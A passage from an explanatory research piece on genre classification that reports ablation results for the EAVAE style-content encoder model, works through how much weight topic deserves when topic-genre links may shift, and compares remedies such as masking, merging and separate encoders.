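The system's test documents came from five sources, including board-game reviews, tutorials and posts about literature. Recall@8 is the share of correct matches that appear in the top eight results. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct match, so a first match in fourth place counts as 0.25.

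| System | Recall@8 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EAVAE | 72.2% | 47.3% |
| Without the training to compare pairs | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| One shared encoder | 58.3% | 44.5% |
| First training stage only | 52.7% | 41.2% |

Using one shared encoder lowered recall by 13.9 points but mean reciprocal rank by only 2.8. Separate encoders brought many more correct matches into the top eight but did less to rank them first. In detecting machine-written text, the complete system also improved only slightly on its first stage alone, scoring 65.7% compared with 65.2% when given one sample of a generator's writing, and 93.5% compared with 90.1% when given five.

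Better matching does not prove that the style vectors are free of content. Man and colleagues assume that the style and content vectors are independent once the document is known, but that could be true even if both vectors contained information about its topic. Training a probe to predict topic from the style vectors would test this more directly.

For genre, researchers could train a system on pairs of texts in the same genre on different topics, and pairs in different genres on the same topic. The system might work well on unfamiliar combinations of topic and genre, but nobody appears to have tested EAVAE in this way.

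### When is topic worth keeping?

Topic can be a legitimate clue to genre, and ignoring it lowers accuracy if a new collection has the same links between topic and genre as the training data. In the invented collection, the style rule is right for 80% of texts whatever their topic. The topic rule is right for the proportion *q* of new texts that have the usual pairing of topic and genre. Switching to style alone therefore improves accuracy only if *q* is below 80%.

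A classifier can rely less on topic without discarding it. If the cues are combined as before and *q* is the share of texts with the usual pairing, the best weight for topic is ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)). This weight is 2.2 when *q* is 90%, 0.8 when it is 70%, and zero when it is 50%. Style has a weight of 1.4, so it decides the label in the last two cases, though topic still affects the probability at 70%. Researchers could estimate *q* from a small labelled sample of the new collection.

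The remedies differ in how much of this choice they leave open:

- **Synthetic and rewritten texts** can make rare combinations, such as reviews of court rulings, seem as common as news reports about them. A classifier may then give up a clue that works on real texts. Collectors can limit this by adding fewer synthetic texts or by matching the mix expected in use.
- **Retraining on attacked texts** can weaken signs of style as well as topic, which may be why English legal texts did worse.
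- **Merging** cost only 0.5 to 1.4 points on each original source in the Russian experiment. It keeps whatever links between topic and genre the collections share, including any that will fail elsewhere.
- **Masking** removes the hidden words for good. A classifier that cannot see "oven" or "flour" has less evidence for a recipe, even if recipes are always about food.
- **Separate encoders** keep topic in the content vector, so a later classifier can use it where it helps. But if genre and topic are linked in the training data, forcing the two vectors to be independent could remove information about genre from the style vector.

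The decision to ignore topic is easier to reverse with prompted models, because an instruction to do so, like those in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, can be removed without retraining. It should be removed for genres partly defined by their subject, such as the Sudanese song lyrics in the Arabic competition.
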